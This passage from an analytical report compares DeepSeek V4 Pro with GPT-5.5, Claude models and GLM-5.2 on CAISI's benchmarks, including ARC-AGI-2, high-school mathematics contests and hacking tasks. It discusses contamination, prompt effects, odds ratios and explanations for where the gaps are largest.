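A wrong effort setting could also have lowered V4 Pro's score by a few points. V4 Flash scored 61.4% at "max" effort, 56.0% at "high" and 46.0% at "low". If V4 Pro accidentally ran at "high", which CAISI's check on GPQA-Diamond could not have revealed, it might have lost about 5 points here. Adding those points back would still leave it far behind GPT-5.5.

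### Does the test measure general reasoning?

The designers think ARC-AGI-2 measures fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on prior knowledge. They tried to make every task different, so that nobody can prepare for a particular one. The tasks require only ideas that young children have, such as counting, symmetry and the notion of an object. Chollet and colleagues found no clear link between human testers' scores and their occupation, mathematical background or experience with puzzles, which suggests that the tasks don't depend on specialised knowledge.

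The early AI results also support the designers, since neither size and knowledge nor skill at the easier ARC-AGI-1 puzzles was enough to do well on ARC-AGI-2. When ARC-AGI-2 launched in March 2025, GPT-4.5, a very large model that answered without reasoning first, scored 0%. Two months later OpenAI's o3, which reasons first, scored 53% on the official test of ARC-AGI-1 but only 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

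Critics argue that models can learn to solve grid puzzles through practice, and that this skill may not carry over to other problems. Some of the best evidence comes from the puzzles' designers. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) looked at the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on one task. The model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that ARC tasks use for those numbers. The test program had mentioned neither colours nor ARC, so the model must have learned the colour code in training.

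Chollet and colleagues conclude that models have seen so many ARC puzzles that they can now "overfit" to the format, even when the test tasks are secret, because those tasks resemble the public ones closely enough for practice to help. They could not tell whether the companies had done this on purpose or how many points it added.

Specialised systems can also solve some of the puzzles. NVARC, which won the 2025 competition, trained on large numbers of artificial puzzles and scored 24% on the private set. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million parameters, scored 8%. V4 Pro has more than 200,000 times as many parameters, and the tiny network can't hold a conversation or do anything else V4 Pro can, so part of the benchmark must be solvable without general intelligence. But both systems scored far below V4 Pro's 46%, which suggests that narrow training alone did not get very far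 on the harder tasks.

Extra software around a model can also raise its score. The company Poetiq built a program that has a model propose a solution, check it and revise it. The program raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%. With GPT-5.2 it reached 75%, but one observer objected that the method was specific to ARC and might not work on real problems, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

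If training on similar puzzles raises scores, some of the 33-point gap may come from GPT-5.5 having had more of that training. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all published ARC scores with their new models in 2025, which gave them a reason to train for the test. DeepSeek left ARC-AGI-2 out of its report on V4 Pro and may have paid less attention to the test. Nobody outside the companies knows how many such puzzles each model was trained on.

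Results on ARC-AGI-3, the next version of the test, give the critics some support. It replaces the still pictures with small games whose goals the model has to discover by acting. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that in May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. They had scored 85% and 76% on ARC-AGI-2. A general ability to handle unfamiliar problems should have led to higher scores on the new test. However, the games also require exploration, planning and memory, so the models could be good at finding rules and still fail.

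ARC-AGI-2 most likely measures a real ability to find rules, in a format that models can practise. GPT-5.5 is almost certainly better than V4 Pro at these puzzles and probably better at finding rules in general, but the gap in general ability could be much smaller than 33 points.

The designers also do not regard the score as a complete measure of intelligence. They consider a system more intelligent if it solves the same puzzle at lower cost, so ARC Prize publishes costs alongside scores. GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% at $1.87 per task, and DeepSeek's V4 Flash scored 61.4% at $0.04. By this standard, DeepSeek's models compare much better than they do in CAISI's table.

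### ARC scores in late 2026

The best models have now nearly solved ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize (2025) reported that the top official score for a commercial model was 37.6% in December 2025. GPT-5.5 raised it to 85.0% in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November. V4 Pro's 46% would have been the best commercial score in early December 2025, less than five months before its release, even though CAISI apparently scored more strictly.

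DeepSeek has also improved quickly. V4.1-Flash scored 72.9% in September, and an update in October scored 78.1%, about 18 points behind GPT-6.2. ARC Prize will stop using ARC-AGI-2 in its official competition after this year, according to its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026).

The gap is far wider on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and the October update of V4.1-Flash at 5.8%. Six months earlier, the best American models had scored below 1%, so DeepSeek's score may soon rise.

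These scores depend heavily on how a model keeps track of what it has already tried. ARC Prize tests some models with a simple program that lets them carry notes forward, and others with memory features that their developers provide. GPT-5.6 officially scored 7.8% in July, compared with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI then reported that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 5 with two more settings switched on, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet accepted such settings as fair if all customers can use them and the developer did not design them for the test. Part of the gap between DeepSeek and OpenAI on ARC-AGI-3 could therefore come from memory features instead of reasoning.

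CAISI has not published a newer comparison in this domain. Its July results table for GLM-5.2 has no abstract reasoning benchmark, and CAISI does not explain why. ARC Prize's results are therefore the only way to follow DeepSeek's progress on these puzzles since May.

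## Mathematics: high-school competition problems

V4 Pro came closer to GPT-5.5 in mathematics than in any other domain. It scored 97% on OTIS-AIME-2025, 96% on PUMaC 2024 and 96% on SMT 2025, while GPT-5.5 scored 100%, 96% and 99%. V4 Pro also beat Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini on all three. However, these problems are too easy to show much about which model is better, and V4 Pro was further behind GPT-5.5 on harder mathematics.

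### The three competitions

CAISI built the three benchmarks from existing competitions. OTIS-AIME-2025 has 30 problems from two practice versions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Evan Chen has the students in his training programme, OTIS, write the problems.

PUMaC 2024 has 55 problems from the Princeton University Mathematics Competition, and SMT 2025 has 58 from the Stanford Math Tournament. Both cover algebra, number theory, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting) and geometry. SMT also covers calculus. CAISI used only problems that can be stated in text alone.

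The OTIS exams were hard for the students who took them. Each gave them three hours for 15 problems, without calculators. According to Chen's *OTIS Mock AIME 2025 Report* (2025), the median official entrant solved 8 problems on the first exam and 9 on the second, and the best scores were 14 and 13. V4 Pro averaged about 29 of the 30 problems across both exams. Chen thinks his practice exams are perhaps 2 to 4 problems harder than the real AIME.

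### A sample problem

One problem in Chen's *OTIS Mock AIME I 2025* (2024) starts with 2,025 green pencils on a table. Every minute, one person removes two pencils at random and another adds one pink pencil. After 2,023 minutes, two pencils are left. The solver has to find the probability that at least one of them is green, write it as a fraction m/n in lowest terms, and give the last three digits of m + n.

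The trick is to follow a single green pencil. When there are N pencils on the table, it survives the next removal with probability (N − 2)/N. To be there at the end, it has to survive every removal from N = 2,025 down to N = 3:

2023/2025 × 2022/2024 × 2021/2023 × … × 2/4 × 1/3 = 2/(2025 × 2024)

Almost everything cancels. The last pencil added is pink and stays on the table, so at most one green pencil can be left. We can therefore add the 2,025 green pencils' chances of being left, which gives 2025 × 2/(2025 × 2024) = 1/1012. So m + n = 1013, and the answer is its last three digits, 013. About 52% of the entrants got it right.

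A solver can also reach 013 without knowing why it is correct. Starting with 3, 4 or 5 pencils gives probabilities of 1, 2/3 and 1/2, which suggests the pattern 2/(N − 1). For 2,025 pencils, that is 2/2024, or 1/1012. CAISI's benchmarks check only the final answer, so a correct guess from a pattern earns the same credit as a full argument.

### How the models compare

The table gives the July decimals where CAISI published them and adds the three models it tested that month.

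| Model | OTIS-AIME-2025 | PUMaC 2024 | SMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 99.5% | 97.7% | 95.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 98.6% | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| V4 Pro | 97.1% | 96.4% | 95.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.1% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 95% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 90% | 93% | 92% |

A model can't score 97.1% in a single run through the 30 OTIS problems, so CAISI must have averaged several runs. The decimals and standard errors for V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 are consistent with seven attempts at each OTIS problem and four at each PUMaC and SMT problem. If so, V4 Pro gave 6 wrong answers out of 210 on OTIS, 8 out of 220 on PUMaC and 10 out of 232 on SMT, while GPT-5.5 gave 0, 8 and 3 wrong answers on the same tests.

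One problem is worth 3.3 points on OTIS, 1.8 on PUMaC and 1.7 on SMT. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by just under one problem on OTIS and just under two on SMT. V4 Pro leads Opus 4.6 by about one and a half problems on OTIS and about one each on PUMaC and SMT. It leads GPT-5.4 mini by about two problems on each benchmark.

As with FrontierScience, the published standard errors are probably too small because of repeated attempts at the same problems. GPT-5.5's lead is 2.4 times the published standard error of the difference on OTIS and about 2 times on SMT, which would normally make chance an unlikely explanation, at least on OTIS. But if all six of V4 Pro's wrong answers on OTIS were to the same problem, a fairer standard error would be nearly 3 points, about as large as the lead.

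CAISI has not published standard errors for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. If both models had as many attempts as V4 Pro, V4 Pro's lead on OTIS is 2.3 standard errors over Opus 4.6 and 3 standard errors over GPT-5.4 mini. Its leads on PUMaC and SMT are all less than 2 standard errors. V4 Pro scored higher than both models on all three competitions, so it is probably a little better at problems of this kind.

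Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Claude models have historically been weaker at mathematics than their general ability would suggest. But Epoch AI found that this gap had almost disappeared by Opus 4.6, so it explains little of V4 Pro's lead.

V4 Pro's reasoning was clearly working in CAISI's mathematics runs, though this is less certain for the SWE-Bench Verified runs. On a similar contest, the February 2026 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), DeepSeek measured V4 Pro at 95.2% with "max" effort and 31.7% with reasoning switched off.

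### Why these benchmarks can't show a large gap

GPT-5.5 answered every OTIS problem correctly every time, so its lead could not have exceeded 3 points, however much better it is at mathematics. The other two benchmarks are nearly saturated as well. V4 Pro and Opus 4.8 score almost the same, as they do on GPQA-Diamond, despite their large gap on PortBench.

Models' scores on the OTIS problems still varied widely in late 2025. The results CAISI published that December ranged from 58% for DeepSeek R1 to 92% for GPT-5, with DeepSeek V3.1 at 78%. By May 2026, even the small GPT-5.4 mini scored 90%.

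The problems were also public long before V4 Pro came out in April 2026. Chen published full solutions to the OTIS exams in February 2025, and CAISI used all three contests in its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* reported. So all four models may have seen problems and answers in training. MathArena, a project that tests models on newly released competitions, found significant contamination of this kind from the 2024 AIME, a similar contest.

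Memorization is unlikely to explain most of V4 Pro's score, though, because the model did about as well on newer contests. LayerLens' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AIME 2026* reports that it scored 96.7% on the 2026 edition of the real AIME, the best result of 14 models. Like the HMMT contest, that exam took place a few months before V4 Pro's release, so its problems had less time to enter the training data. LayerLens also describes a difficult counting problem that V4 Pro got wrong by extending a pattern that did not hold, and the shortcut for the pencil problem carries the same risk.

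### The effect of the prompt

Small changes to the prompt can shift scores by more than the gap between the models. In July, CAISI said it had run the mathematics benchmarks with a prompt from Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2. The prompt tells the model to give an explanation, an exact final answer and its confidence as a percentage. Without it, scores were 5 to 10% lower. GPT-5.5's largest lead over V4 Pro on these benchmarks is 3 points.

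CAISI has not explained why the prompt helps, but it may make the final answer easier for the grader to find. Epoch AI handles this differently in *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025*, which has the same 30 problems plus 15 from the previous year. Epoch AI asks the model to end its reply with the word "ANSWER" and a number. Another model then grades the reply and can accept a correct answer in a different format.

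It is not known whether CAISI ran V4 Pro with Z.ai's prompt. The note appears in the report on GLM-5.2, which came out in June, while V4 Pro's scores seem to date from April. V4 Pro fell at most 4.3 points short of a perfect score on the three benchmarks, so it can't have lost the full 5% on any of them. Either CAISI was already using this prompt, or one that worked about as well, or V4 Pro depends on the prompt less than other models do.

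Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini had more to gain from the prompt. If CAISI tested them without it, their scores may be several points too low, and correcting them could erase V4 Pro's lead. CAISI's December scores might be too low for the same reason, in which case the models have improved less since then than it appears.

### Harder mathematics

V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by much more on some harder problems, such as those in Apex 2025. This MathArena collection (the platform is described in *Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026) has 12 contest problems that the leading models of 2025 could not reliably solve. Wizwand's *Mathematical Problem Solving on Apex 2025* lists GPT-5.5 at 80%, Opus 4.6 at 34% and V4 Pro at 28%.

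DeepSeek reported a higher Apex score for V4 Pro, 38.3%. Both figures are for "max" effort, so the reasoning setting does not explain the difference. The difference could be due to chance, since one problem is worth 8 points. Even with DeepSeek's figure, V4 Pro would be 42 points behind GPT-5.5, or about five problems.

Apex also requires only a final answer. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) includes a test called ProverBench, in which models write complete proofs in ordinary mathematical language. One part is at undergraduate level. The other, harder part is labelled QE, presumably for the qualifying exams that doctoral students take. GPT-5.5 led V4 Pro by 10.5 points on the undergraduate part and 8.9 on QE.

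The table shows these results beside those from DeepSeek's own tests. IMOAnswerBench consists of olympiad problems with short answers. All scores are out of 100, and a dash means the source gives no score.

| Test | Source | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT February 2026 | DeepSeek | 95.2 | 96.2 | 97.7 | – |
| IMOAnswerBench | DeepSeek | 89.8 | 75.3 | 91.4 | – |
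| Apex 2025 | DeepSeek | 38.3 | 34.5 | 54.1 | – |
| Apex 2025 | Wizwand | 28.1 | 34.5 | 54.2 | 80.2 |
| ProverBench, undergraduate | *AdvancedMathBench* | 54.0 | – | – | 64.5 |
| ProverBench, QE | *AdvancedMathBench* | 40.0 | – | – | 48.9 |

V4 Pro had the best ProverBench scores of any open-weight model in the comparison, and it matched the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on the QE part. GPT-5.2 scored 53.0 on the undergraduate part, almost level with V4 Pro, but only 26.7 on the QE part. V4 Pro clearly leads Opus 4.6 on IMOAnswerBench but has no consistent lead on HMMT or Apex.

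The software around a model can also change its results on hard problems. *STAR-PólyaMath* (2026) describes a system that coordinates several GPT-5.5 agents, changes the plan when they stop making progress and keeps a record of earlier attempts. The system scored 94% on Apex, compared with 80% for GPT-5.5 alone. DeepSeek reported a perfect 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, by combining V4's ordinary reasoning with formal proofs that a computer can check and using a lot of computing power. This result shows what V4 can do with extensive support, but it can't be compared with the score of a single model answering on its own.

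V4 Pro also reached the gold-medal standard on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in a test by Cline, which makes a coding agent. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports a score of 30 out of 42, one point above the gold cutoff. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42, and the median human contestant scored 16. V4 Pro earned full marks on three of the six problems and 2 to 4 out of 7 on each of the others. GLM-5.2 scored 21, although CAISI had found it about equal to V4 Pro on the high-school contests.

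Cline ran several attempts and kept each model's best score on every problem, which makes these IMO scores higher than single attempts would. AI models graded the proofs without knowing which model had written each one. Cline does not say which version of V4 Pro it used, and it did not test GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.6.

FrontierMath is harder still. Its original problems typically take a researcher in the field several hours, and sometimes days. Comparisons between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on it need some care because scores from before and after a June 2026 update aren't directly comparable. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of its problems, an advantage DeepSeek does not have.

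The August version of V4 Pro scored 38.4% on Riemann-bench, another test of research mathematics, according to Surge AI, which runs the test. CAISI's scores of 96% and 97% are therefore poor predictors of how well DeepSeek's models handle research problems.

AI had moved well beyond school contests by late 2026. Models had solved many open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to Cline. In September, Epoch AI launched a benchmark of 68 more that were still unsolved. Epoch AI also found that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial part of the research.

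## Where the gap was largest, and what might explain it

V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 most in hacking, rewriting programs and picture puzzles, by 33 to 39 percentage points. On the other six benchmarks, the gap was at most about 7 points. V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 both scored lowest on the same three benchmarks, so part of the pattern is probably due to the other six being too easy to show a large gap. That doesn't explain everything, because Chinese models have been especially weak in CAISI's hacking tests since 2025.

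### The ranking in percentage points

CAISI published the scores but did not rank the gaps. Each gap in the table is the other model's percentage minus V4 Pro's May percentage, so a negative number means V4 Pro was ahead.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5's lead | Opus 4.6's lead | GPT-5.4 mini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39 | 14 | 0 |
| PortBench | 34 | 16 | −3 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 33 | 17 | no score |
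| SWE-Bench Verified | 7 | 5 | −1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 6 | 1 | −3 |
| FrontierScience | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | 3 | −5 | −7 |
| SMT 2025 | 3 | −2 | −4 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 0 | −1 | −3 |

The order of the three largest gaps is uncertain. GPT-5.5's lead is 6 points larger in hacking than on the picture puzzles, but the standard error of that difference is about 7 points, and more if CAISI's estimate of V4 Pro's hacking score is off. The drop from the third-largest gap to the fourth is much more reliable, at 26 points, almost four times its standard error.

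V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by the most on the same three benchmarks, but in a different order, with ARC-AGI-2 first and hacking third. The three gaps are again too close in size to rank. Hacking drops because GPT-5.5 is so far ahead of every other model there, leading V4 Pro by 39 points and Opus 4.6 by 25. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks: FrontierScience and the three mathematics contests.

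GPT-5.5's average lead over V4 Pro was 39 points in cybersecurity, 33 in abstract reasoning, 20.5 in software engineering, 5.5 in natural sciences and 2 in mathematics. The software average is misleading, since neither software benchmark had a gap near 20 points. Opus 4.6 led V4 Pro by 17 points in abstract reasoning, 14 in cybersecurity and 10.5 in software engineering, but trailed it by half a point in natural sciences and almost 3 points in mathematics.

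### The ranking in odds

Percentage points make gaps near 100% look small. On SMT 2025, GPT-5.5 was only 3 points ahead, but V4 Pro gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Odds show these gaps better. The next table uses CAISI's decimal scores from July where they exist.

| Benchmark | V4 Pro's odds | GPT-5.5's odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 0.47 | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| PortBench | 0.78 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
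| ARC-AGI-2 | 0.85 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| SMT 2025 | 22 | 76 | 3.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 9.4 | 21 | 2.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 2.8 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| FrontierScience | 2.8 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 27 | 27 | 1.0 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | 33 | no failures | undefined |

The top three stay the same, but SMT 2025 moves up to fourth and SWE-Bench Verified falls to sixth. OTIS-AIME-2025 has no ratio because GPT-5.5 made no mistakes. If it had given one wrong answer in the 210 attempts CAISI seems to have run, the ratio would be about 6, the highest in the table.

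Ratios based on so few mistakes are very uncertain. The ratio of 3.4 for SMT 2025 comes from about 10 wrong answers by V4 Pro and 3 by GPT-5.5. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9, which would put V4 Pro slightly ahead, to about 12. The interval for hacking would be about 3.6 to 7.3 if V4 Pro had attempted every challenge. V4 Pro could therefore be as far behind in school mathematics as in hacking, or not behind at all.

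Measured by odds of success, V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 most on the same three benchmarks as before, where Opus 4.6's odds are 1.8 to 2.0 times V4 Pro's. V4 Pro's lead on OTIS-AIME-2025 is larger, with odds about three times Opus 4.6's.

### V4 Pro's place in the overall score

V4 Pro ranks third of the four models in CAISI's overall capability score, with 800 (95% confidence interval 772 to 828), ahead of GPT-5.4 mini with 749 (703 to 795). The intervals overlap, but two scores can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap a little, so it is better to look at the difference between the scores.

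The difference is 51 points. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the interval on that difference is ± √(28² + 46²), or about ± 54, so V4 Pro's true lead could be anywhere from −3 to 105 points. Two equally capable models would score at least this far apart about 6% of the time.

V4 Pro is therefore probably better than GPT-5.4 mini. Based on whole-percentage scores, it did at least as well on all eight benchmarks that both models have scores for. GPT-5.4 mini's missing ARC-AGI-2 result could have raised or lowered its overall score. Opus 4.6's lead over V4 Pro is much clearer, at 199 ± 39 points.

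The overall score also depends on how CAISI weights the benchmarks. Each domain counts for a fifth, split equally among its benchmarks. CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 are the only benchmarks in their domains, so each counts for a fifth, while PortBench counts for a tenth and each mathematics contest for a fifteenth. The first three have the large gaps, and together they carry half the weight although they are only a third of the benchmarks. GPT-5.5's average lead over V4 Pro is 20 points with these weights and would be 14 points if every benchmark counted equally.

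These shares apply to the nine benchmarks in the May table. CAISI also used older benchmarks to fit the score and has not explained how it treats those a model wasn't tested on. The 15 benchmarks CAISI names in its July report do not include ARC-AGI-2, so the overall scores in that report cover only four domains and are not directly comparable with the May scores.

Other organisations combine different tests and get different results. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that the gap between American and Chinese models widens in CAISI's chart but stays fairly steady in Artificial Analysis' index. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) also cites simulations in which item response theory gave unstable rankings when the sample of models was small or consisted of clusters of similar models. CAISI used item response theory to fit its score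 to 35 models, several of them from the same few companies.

### Why the overall gap looks larger than any single gap

GPT-5.5's lead in the overall score means that its odds of solving any given task are about 12 times V4 Pro's by CAISI's May description of the scale, and about 14 times by its July description. But the highest odds ratio on any single benchmark is 5.1, excluding OTIS-AIME-2025, where the ratio is undefined.

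This is not a mistake. The 12 to 14 applies to one task at a time, while the benchmark ratios compare averages over many tasks. Averaging easy and hard tasks makes the ratio smaller. Suppose a benchmark has only two tasks and the stronger model's odds are 14 times the weaker model's on both:

| | Easy task | Hard task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| Stronger model | 99.6% | 42% | 71% |
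| Ratio of odds | 14 | 14 | 2.4 |

The stronger model has almost no room to improve on the easy task, and it still fails the hard task more than half the time. Its average rises only to 71%, or odds of 2.4, compared with odds of 1 for the weaker model.

Statisticians call the odds ratio "non-collapsible" because taking another risk factor into account can change it even when that factor does not bias the comparison (Pearce, 2026, *Collapsibility in case-control studies*). *Making apples from oranges* gives an example in which a treatment multiplies every patient's odds of some outcome by ten. Because the patients start with very different odds, the odds ratio for the whole group is only about 1.6.

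A ratio of 5 on the hacking benchmark is compatible with a ratio of 14 on each challenge if the challenges vary enough in difficulty. The tie on PUMaC 2024 is harder to reconcile with a ratio of 14. Either GPT-5.5 scored a little low there by chance, or its lead in contest mathematics is smaller than its overall lead.

### DeepSeek's choice of tests and CAISI's

CAISI noticed that V4 Pro does better on the tests DeepSeek reported than on CAISI's own. According to DeepSeek's results, V4 Pro is about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI's results put it closer to GPT-5, which OpenAI released eight months before V4 Pro.

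Developers have a reason to report tests on which their model does well. CAISI could also have picked tests to make V4 Pro look bad, but it says it chose its tests in advance, though it doesn't say when. None of the three benchmarks with large gaps appears in the results table CAISI published in December 2025, so it seems to have added them to its published comparisons of Chinese models later.

CAISI's chart comparing the two sets of tests is more selective than its full table. One half shows benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, and the other shows only the benchmarks from CAISI's list on which V4 Pro lags, which leaves out the mathematics contests. A reader who sees only the chart would get too negative an impression of V4 Pro.

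The choice of tests can't fully explain the disagreement. DeepSeek and CAISI both used SWE-Bench Verified, but V4 Pro scored 7 points lower in CAISI's setup. V4 Pro also did well on CAISI's three mathematics contests, even though DeepSeek's mathematics results came from other competitions.

### Three possible explanations

All three benchmarks with large gaps are hard, two are held-out, and two are agentic. Most of the other benchmarks lack these features. As a rough measure of difficulty, the last column of the table shows how many points Opus 4.6 fell short of 100%.

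| Benchmark | GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro | Held-out | Agentic | Points Opus 4.6 missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39 | no | yes | 54 |
| PortBench | 34 | yes | yes | 40 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 33 | yes | no | 37 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 7 | no | yes | 21 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 6 | no | no | 9 |
| FrontierScience | 5 | no | no | 28 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | 3 | no | no | 8 |
| SMT 2025 | 3 | no | no | 6 |
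| PUMaC 2024 | 0 | no | no | 5 |

V4 Pro may have learned more from published test tasks than GPT-5.5 did, which would raise its scores on public benchmarks but not on unpublished ones. The gaps on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 fit this explanation, but the gap in hacking does not, because it is the largest even though the challenges are public.

Evidence from another benchmark also goes against this explanation. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) tests how well models use software tools, with 500 public tasks and 500 private ones. On average, OpenAI's models scored 8.4 points higher on the public tasks than on the private ones, Anthropic's 4.8 and open-source models 3.8. Only Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, did better on the private tasks, and the difference was slight. If the same pattern held for CAISI's benchmarks, keeping the tasks secret would hurt GPT-5.5 more than V4 Pro. However, the comparison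 covers few models, and *MCP-Atlas* treats these differences as a warning sign rather than proof that any model memorised tasks.

*MCP-Atlas* can't rule out a weaker version of the idea, because its private tasks are of the same kind as its public ones and developers can practise for both. As *LLM Olympiad* (2026) points out, splitting a benchmark this way still lets developers train too narrowly for one type of task. Nobody outside CAISI has seen any PortBench tasks, so developers have had no examples to practise on, and a model that relies on such practice would do worse there. *LLM Olympiad* also notes that secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to work out why a score is high or low. They can't look through V4 Pro's failed PortBench programs to see what went wrong.

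**Long agentic tasks.** V4 Pro may lose track of long pieces of work, or make small mistakes that add up. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and another 98%. If every step must be right, they would complete a 10-step task about 90% and 82% of the time, and a 50-step task about 61% and 36% of the time. A small difference on short tasks can therefore become a large one on long tasks.

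This fits the hacking and program-rewriting results, and also AISI's, where V4 Pro did relatively worse on a long simulated attack than on short tasks. SWE-Bench Verified is agentic too and has a gap of only 7 points, but most of its repairs are short. The picture puzzles are the exception, because they are not agentic and V4 Pro was still 33 points behind.

Results for other open-weight models are less discouraging. METR, a nonprofit research group, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model fails half the time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, used METR's data to estimate that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones. Mozilla also estimated that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, which, combined with the 4.4-month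 lag, implies that the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open ones can. GLM-5.2 was only about 4 points behind Claude Opus 4.8 on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, but 19 points behind on PortBench.

Mozilla's estimate has limits as evidence about V4 Pro. It describes the best open-weight models, and Mozilla campaigns for open models. It may also rest on few direct measurements, because Costa found no METR result in August for any of the 35 open-weight models in a sample of 62 models.

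**Difficulty.** GPT-5.5 may be well ahead of V4 Pro in most subjects, with only the hard benchmarks able to show it. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, explain how this works. The gap between two models on a benchmark is the average of their gaps on the individual questions:

gap = (1/n) × Σ [s₁(zᵢ) − s₂(zᵢ)]

Here n is the number of questions, zᵢ is the difficulty of question i, and s₁ and s₂ are the two models' chances of answering a question of that difficulty correctly. If the models differ only on hard questions and the benchmark has few of them, the gap will be small. Sun and colleagues estimated the difficulty of the questions in 25 popular benchmarks and found that in 10 of the benchmarks, the questions were far from evenly spread from easy to hard.

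If GPT-5.5's odds of answering correctly were 14 times V4 Pro's on every question, CAISI's formula would give GPT-5.5 a 93% chance where V4 Pro has 50%, a gap of 43 points. Where V4 Pro has a 96% chance, GPT-5.5 would have 99.7%, a gap of less than 4 points. V4 Pro scored about 96% on the mathematics contests, so gaps of 0 to 3 points there are not surprising even if GPT-5.5 is much better.

The table uses Opus 4.6's scores to measure difficulty. Using V4 Pro's own scores would be circular, since a low score by V4 Pro automatically widens the gap. The three benchmarks on which Opus 4.6 missed the most points also have the three largest gaps, in the same order.

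FrontierScience and SWE-Bench Verified are harder to explain. Opus 4.6 missed 28 points on FrontierScience, not many fewer than the 37 it missed on ARC-AGI-2, but GPT-5.5 led V4 Pro by only 5 points on FrontierScience, compared with 33 on ARC-AGI-2. The difference is clearer when GPT-5.5's lead is measured as a share of V4 Pro's failures. That share was 57% in hacking, 61% on both PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, 53% on GPQA-Diamond and 70% on SMT 2025, but only 28% on SWE-Bench Verified and 21% on FrontierScience.

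Faulty tests probably explain the result on SWE-Bench Verified. They make it hard for a model to score above about 84% unless it has memorized the official fixes. V4 Pro was only about 10 points below that practical limit, which left GPT-5.5 little room to score higher, and it led by 7 points. FrontierScience may have a similar limit, since none of the seven models CAISI tested scored above 83%, but there is no direct evidence of one. V4 Pro may also really be closer to GPT-5.5 in science than in other subjects.

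Of the possible explanations, task difficulty fits the nine results best. It partly overlaps with task length, since a long task is hard even if each step is easy. But nine benchmarks are too few to separate the explanations, especially as only three have large gaps. Giving the same models short and long tasks of equal difficulty, or public and secret tasks of the same kind, would help. CAISI has published no such comparison.

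### The same pattern in other Chinese models

V4 Pro can be compared with the DeepSeek models CAISI evaluated earlier. In September 2025, NIST reported that those models lagged most in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, described the science and mathematics results as near parity.

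The scores CAISI published in December 2025 allow this check for DeepSeek V3.1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, and CAISI's July report allows it for GLM-5.2. For each domain, the table shows how far each model was, on average, behind OpenAI's best model in the same evaluation (GPT-5 in 2025 and GPT-5.5 in 2026).

| Domain | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
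| Cybersecurity | 31.2 | 24.3 | 39 | 25.3 |
| Software engineering | 8.2 | 6.8 | 20.5 | 21.0 |
| Natural sciences and general knowledge | 4.6 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | 10.0 | 3.2 | 2 | 1.1 |

Cybersecurity has the largest gap for all four models. The sizes of the gaps can't be compared across years because CAISI used different benchmarks. Abstract reasoning is missing from this comparison because CAISI has tested only V4 Pro on it.

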